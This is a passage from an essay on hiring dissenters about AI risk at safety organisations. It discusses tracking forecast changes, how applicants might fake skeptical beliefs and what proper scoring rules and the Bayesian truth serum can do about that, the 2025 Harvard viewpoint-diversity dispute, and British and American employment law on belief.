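Some questions should be answerable within a year or two, so that the employer can check whether people whose views moved toward the team's became more accurate. It's unclear how much the answers show about longer-term beliefs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when respondents expected HLMI and when they expected nearer milestones. A team would therefore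 need to ask both short-term and long-term questions.

Three further measures would make the results easier to interpret:

- **A quick repeat.** Everyone answers again two weeks after joining, before much can have changed. If the two answers typically differ by 0.7 in log-odds, about the distance between 33% and 50%, then a later shift of that size in one person means little. A shift of 1.4, from 1% to about 4%, would be harder to dismiss.
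- **A comparison group.** People outside the team who started with similar views answer the same questions. If Kira goes from 1% to 10% and similar outsiders go from 1% to 5%, public news probably explains about two thirds of her movement in log-odds. The rest could come from pressure, or from unpublished results that she saw at work.
- **Random exposure.** Before each repeat, the survey shows the team's median for a randomly chosen half of the questions. If people move toward the team more on those questions, seeing the median caused the difference. This wouldn't capture influence from ordinary conversation, which reaches people whatever the survey shows them.

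The employer should also keep the forecasts of people who leave and ask them the same questions before they go. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Private forecasts | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Move, in either direction | New evidence in the written reasons; similar outsiders often move too |
| Conformity | Move toward the team | No new evidence; larger moves after seeing the team's median |
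| Silence | Stay the same | Fewer objections in meetings |
| Departure | Stay the same for each person, while the team's spread shrinks | People who leave started further from the team's median than people who stay |

One employer would rarely hire enough dissenters to draw firm conclusions. If ten dissenters hired across several organisations answered the same questions, an average shift of about 0.45 in log-odds would be as easy to distinguish from noise as a shift of 1.4 in one person. The organisations would have to agree on the wording before the first hire started work, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a person's starting beliefs after a year in the job.

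## Whether candidates can fake a dissenting view

The monitoring described in the last section assumes that Kira believed the risk was 1% when she applied. Suppose she believed it was 30% and wrote 1% because she had heard that the employer wanted skeptics. Her forecasts would then look like lasting dissent if she kept lying after she was hired, or like very fast conformity if she stopped.

Applicants to AI safety organisations probably have more reason to exaggerate their worry than to hide it, since some employers want people committed to the mission. If an employer advertised for skeptics, applicants would have reason to exaggerate their doubts instead.

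### Why paying for accuracy isn't enough

An employer could try to make lying expensive by paying candidates for accurate forecasts. Suppose Leo thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI developer will have to shut down a system for seeking power by the end of next year. He suspects that the employer wants someone who thinks this is very unlikely. The employer pays by the Brier rule, a proper scoring rule based on squared error, with a stake of $1,000. If Leo reports a probability $r$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, he gets

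$$1000\left[1-(r-y)^2\right]$$

If a candidate's real credence is $p$, reporting $r$ instead costs him $1000(p-r)^2$ dollars on average. Reporting 2% when he believes 30% costs him 1000 × 0.28², or about $78.

That is far less than a job is worth. If Leo values this one at $20,000 more than his next-best option, and the lie raises his chance of getting it by ten percentage points, he gains $2,000 on average. The stake would have to be over $25,000 per candidate for honesty to pay better. A smaller lie, such as reporting 20%, would cost him only $10.

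Even without a job at stake, payments don't reveal beliefs perfectly. People who dislike risk can make their payment more predictable by moving their answers toward 50%. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) presents a correction for attitudes to risk and tests it on forecasts of stock performance. The correction reduced the inconsistencies in people's probabilities but didn't eliminate them.

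The payment rule works worse for questions about extinction, because Leo would be paid only if humanity survived. He would then get $1000(1-r^2)$ for reporting a probability of $r$. His best answer is zero whatever he believes, so the rule would reward him for pretending to be a skeptic.

A bet can avoid this problem if the skeptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. An employer could ask a self-described skeptic to pay $100 now in return for $120 if humanity survives to some date. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 1% expects to get back about $119, while someone who puts it at 30% expects $84. But a candidate faking skepticism would accept an expected loss of $16 to get a job.

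Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for an outcome, but it would pay Leo for knowing other people's views, not for revealing his own.

### The Bayesian truth serum

*Collective Revelation* describes other methods that also use people's predictions of each other's answers in place of a known outcome. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, from Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

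Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of people who choose answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_k$ one person's own prediction. Someone who chooses answer $j$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_j}{\bar y_j}+\alpha\sum_k \bar x_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k}$$

The first term is positive if the answer is surprisingly common. The second, weighted by the positive number $\alpha$, is zero if the person's predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

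Suppose we ask 100 people whether they put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. Thirty say yes, and they predict that 30% of the group will say yes. The seventy who say no predict 17%, because people tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think. The geometric mean of all 100 predictions is about 20%, so "yes" is more common than predicted and scores about 0.4, while "no" scores about −0.12.

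The seventy would have scored higher by lying, but they could not have known that. If only 17% had answered "yes", as they expected, "yes" would have scored about −0.10 and "no" about 0.03. So both groups expect to do best by telling the truth. Prelec emphasises that this holds even for people who think they are in a minority, which an employer looking for dissenters would need.

The method has worked in some experiments. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, asked about 2,000 academic psychologists whether they had ever bent the rules of research. They told one group that answers the serum scored as more truthful would mean a larger donation to charity. In that group, 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% of a control group. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to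 1.7%. The higher figures are probably more accurate, since few people would falsely confess, but nobody could check. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the serum made answers more honest on questions for which they knew roughly how a group of honest people would answer.

No one in either study could get a job by giving a particular answer. If each point of the score were worth $1,000, one of the seventy would expect to lose roughly $130 by falsely answering "yes", so the job would again be worth more than the payment. Hiring the highest scorer wouldn't help either. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same first term, so the job would go to whoever best predicted the other candidates' answers.

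Candidates can also coordinate. If ten of the seventy agree to say "yes" and to predict that 40% of the group will do so, "yes" scores about 0.60 and "no" about −0.24. The ten also predict the share exactly. They may not need to talk to each other, because everyone who reads an advertisement for skeptics gets the same hint.

Prelec's result also relies on a large group of people who start with the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. One job may attract only twenty applicants, and people who disagree about AI may not share those assumptions. An employer would have trouble explaining Prelec's formula to candidates. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

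### What applicants do on personality tests

Job applicants can also give flattering answers on personality tests without penalty, and psychologists have measured how much they do this. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants.

| Trait | How much higher applicants scored (standard deviations) |
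|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 |
| Emotional stability | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 |

The largest differences are on traits that almost any employer would want. The pattern differs for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants adjust their answers to what they think the job requires. People can also fake more than applicants typically do. *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 1999) found that people told to make a good impression scored about half to two thirds of a standard deviation higher than people who answered honestly.

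A difference of 0.45 standard deviations can matter a great deal when an employer takes only the highest scorers. If 10% of honest people would pass a cutoff, raising all their scores by that amount would let about 20% pass.

Faking may be less of a problem than this suggests. In *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) studied 5,266 people who applied for a job, were rejected, and took the same test again six months later. They had good reason to improve their answers, but at most 5.2% did on any scale. However, they may have given flattering answers both times, and a rejection doesn't tell an applicant which answers to change.

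A belief questionnaire would probably be easier to fake than a personality test. A personality test infers each trait from many questions, whereas P(doom) is a single number, and an employer who advertises for skeptics has told candidates that it wants a low one. In the 2026 survey of safety leaders, the middle half of the answers spanned 1.8 in log-odds, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 if the answers follow a bell curve. Exaggerating by 0.45 standard deviations would turn a real 25% into about 15%, but a candidate could just as easily write 1%, a shift of 2.6 standard deviations.

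Faking also does the most damage when the view an employer wants is rare. Suppose 100 people apply, and five of them really put the risk at 1%. If a tenth of the others pretend to, nine or ten people will be faking, which is about two thirds of those who claim to be skeptics.

Universities have had a similar problem with job applicants' statements of commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of views in universities, reports critics' claims that these statements encourage "performative conformity rather than genuine diversity of thought". Requiring candidates to state a dissenting view could have the same effect.

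### The demand on Harvard

The closest any institution has come to hiring by measured belief is probably a demand that Harvard University refused. In a letter of 11 April 2025, the U.S. government (2025) made continued federal funding depend on a long list of changes, including these:

- Harvard would pay an outside party, acceptable to the government, to audit students, faculty, staff and leadership for "viewpoint diversity", department by department.
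- Any department that failed would have to hire a "critical mass" of new faculty with other views.
- If its existing faculty weren't capable of doing so, a related department would take over its hiring.
- The audit would happen every year until at least the end of 2028.

The letter also told Harvard to abolish all "ideological litmus tests" in hiring, but it didn't explain how a department could hire people for their views without testing for them.

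Harvard (2025) rejected the terms three days later. Its lawyers wrote that the demands violated the First Amendment and bypassed the procedures that Congress requires before the government can impose such remedies. But Garber (2025), in *Letter from Harvard President Alan M. Garber*, agreed with the education secretary's aim that Harvard should "embrace a multiplicity of viewpoints".

Many of the objections were about measurement. The American Association of University Professors' *Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity* points out that the Trump administration's letter to Harvard never defined viewpoint diversity, and that advocates want to add some missing views but not others, without giving a standard for choosing. Amar and Brownstein (2025), in *The Internal Incoherence of the Trump Administration's Demand Letter to Harvard*, ask whether an economics department would need a critical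 mass of Marxists. They also argue that a small department that hires only on merit will often lack a range of views. Even if a tenth of a field held some view, a department of ten chosen without regard to it would have no one who held it about 35% of the time. Deseret News (2025) quotes a critic who says that any government overseer would have to discriminate by viewpoint to decide which views count.

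Deseret News also describes a criterion from the Harvard professor Tyler VanderWeele, who would have universities recruit people with unpopular views if many people hold those views, nobody has clearly refuted them, and they influence culture and policy. The AAUP essay replies that this could let in believers in political conspiracy theories, and that once researchers have settled a question, such as the structure of DNA, they are right to ignore the losing theories. That reply is much weaker for AI risk, which is still an open question. An AI safety employer could also define the belief it wants much more precisely than the letter did, by naming an event, a date and a range of probabilities.

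A precise definition wouldn't help with the incentives, though. Morton (2025), a philosopher, writes that the libertarian Robert Nozick knew he was free to change his mind because his university had hired him for the quality of his work. The Washington Examiner's *A warning much too late to spare academia* quotes her warning that hiring by politics would reward people who "have and maintain" certain positions. The blogger ayjay agrees in *viewpoint diversity revisited* with her argument that someone hired for a view would be wise to read only what supports it. He says that if he were offered such a job, he would ask, "What happens if I change my mind?"

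Even if Kira is honest when she applies, she could start faking two years later, when new evidence changes her mind but she fears that her job depends on staying at 1%. Hiding her forecasts from managers (see section 9) would reduce that fear, and so would a written promise that her job doesn't depend on her forecasts.

After Harvard refused, the government cut its research funding. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the cuts were illegal retaliation, and KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026) reports that the funding has resumed. An appeals court heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), the government argues that the dispute is about contracts, which only a different court can decide. The appeal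 may therefore end without a ruling on whether a government can demand hiring by viewpoint. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), published on 20 November, mentions the hearing but no decision.

Harvard has meanwhile begun its own version. *Garber Tells Faculty Endowed Professorships for Viewpoint Diversity Will Not Solely Target Conservatives* (Gerstein, 2026) reports that the university is seeking donations of $10 million each for "viewpoint diverse" professorships. Garber told faculty the aim was to avoid a "monoculture". Most respondents to a faculty survey opposed asking donors for this money, and some professors said that viewpoint diversity was hard to define in their fields. The government has also issued a broader rule requiring accreditors to examine universities' policies on intellectual diversity.

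Even people who want more ideological diversity disagree about hiring for it. The Harvard Gazette's *Don't mince words, Radcliffe told scholars. It worked* (2026) describes a paper by 15 scholars with a wide range of political views. They largely agreed that most universities need more ideas associated with conservatism, but disagreed about whether to hire directly for ideological diversity.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

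The best protection against faking is probably evidence from before the candidate had a reason to lie. If Leo published an essay in 2023 arguing that AI takeover was very unlikely, he can't have written it to get a job advertised in 2026. Dated forecasts on a public site are useful for the same reason, and they also show how accurate he has been on questions that have since been settled.

In the example with 100 applicants, suppose four of the five real skeptics have such a record, but only one in ten of the false skeptics does. If an employer considered only candidates with a record, about 80% of them would be sincere, instead of one third, but the employer would also exclude one of the five real skeptics.

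Requiring a record of past dissent may exclude the most useful dissenters. Some people in AI safety hide their doubts from colleagues, so a sincere dissenter may have nothing to show. People also change their minds, so an employer should ask whether the candidate still agrees with an old essay, and should accept a well-explained "no" as a sign of honesty. Anonymous forecasts need more caution, because someone could keep two accounts with opposite forecasts and show only the convenient one. If employers regularly hired by such records, some people would start building them in advance, though defending a view in public for years is much harder than entering a forecast.

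*Work samples* are short pieces of the actual job. An employer could pay candidates for a day's work finding flaws in one of its research plans. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the correlation between work samples and later job performance at about 0.33, which makes them useful but far from decisive. A candidate can't fake finding a real flaw. But a worried researcher who is good at criticism might find the same flaw as a skeptic, so a work sample shows what someone can contribute, not what they believe. That is enough for some jobs, but not if the employer wants the benefits that sincere dissenters had over devil's advocates in the experiments in section 8.

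Caplan, the economist who made the bet with Yudkowsky, also proposed the *ideological Turing test*, modeled on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a human in conversation. A person answers questions as an opponent would, and judges who hold the opposing view try to tell those answers from ones given by their own side. The person passes if the judges do no better than chance.

This test is a poor check of whether someone is a real skeptic, because a worried person who can write a convincing skeptic's essay will pass. It is more useful when a self-described skeptic has to make the case for concern to worried judges. A pass wouldn't show that the candidate is sincere, but it would show that they understand the arguments they say they reject, which, according to the evidence in section 9, makes a sincere view more likely to last.

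An employer would also need a fair number of judges. If ten judges each compare a candidate's essay with a real one and guess at random, there is about a one in twenty chance that eight or more will be right. So even eight correct guesses would be only modest evidence that the candidate had failed.

An employer can also remove much of the reason to lie by never asking about beliefs during hiring. It could use published work to decide whom to invite, choose among them by the quality of their work, and ask for private forecasts only after the new hires start. The employer would have less control over the team's mix of views, but the forecasts would be more likely to be honest.

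### Legal limits

In some countries, choosing staff by belief may also be illegal. British law protects employees and job applicants from discrimination because of religion or philosophical belief, and also because of a lack of belief. The leading case on what counts as a philosophical belief is *Grainger v Nicholson*, from 2009. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that it had dismissed him because he believed in man-made climate change and a moral duty to act on it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify. According to its test, a belief must:

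- be genuinely held;
- be a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

There is no known ruling on beliefs about AI risk. A 1% estimate that someone would revise after the next experiment looks like an opinion based on present information, so it would probably fail the second condition. A deep conviction that humanity has a duty not to build superhuman machines, which shapes how someone lives and works, looks much more like Nicholson's belief. An employer would take a larger legal risk by rejecting applicants for holding or lacking that conviction than by asking them for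 a forecast. British law allows an employer to require a particular belief if the job genuinely needs it and the requirement is proportionate, but wanting a wider range of forecasts might not be enough.

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union puts extra restrictions on storing information that reveals political opinions or philosophical beliefs. Such information could include some answers to a questionnaire about AI.

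American federal law gives private employers more freedom. It bans discrimination based on religion but not, in general, on political or other secular beliefs, and the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Some places have stricter laws, such as California, which protects employees' political activities, and Washington, D.C., which bans discrimination based on political affiliation. An organisation that hires in several countries would need to check each country's law before asking applicants for their P(doom).
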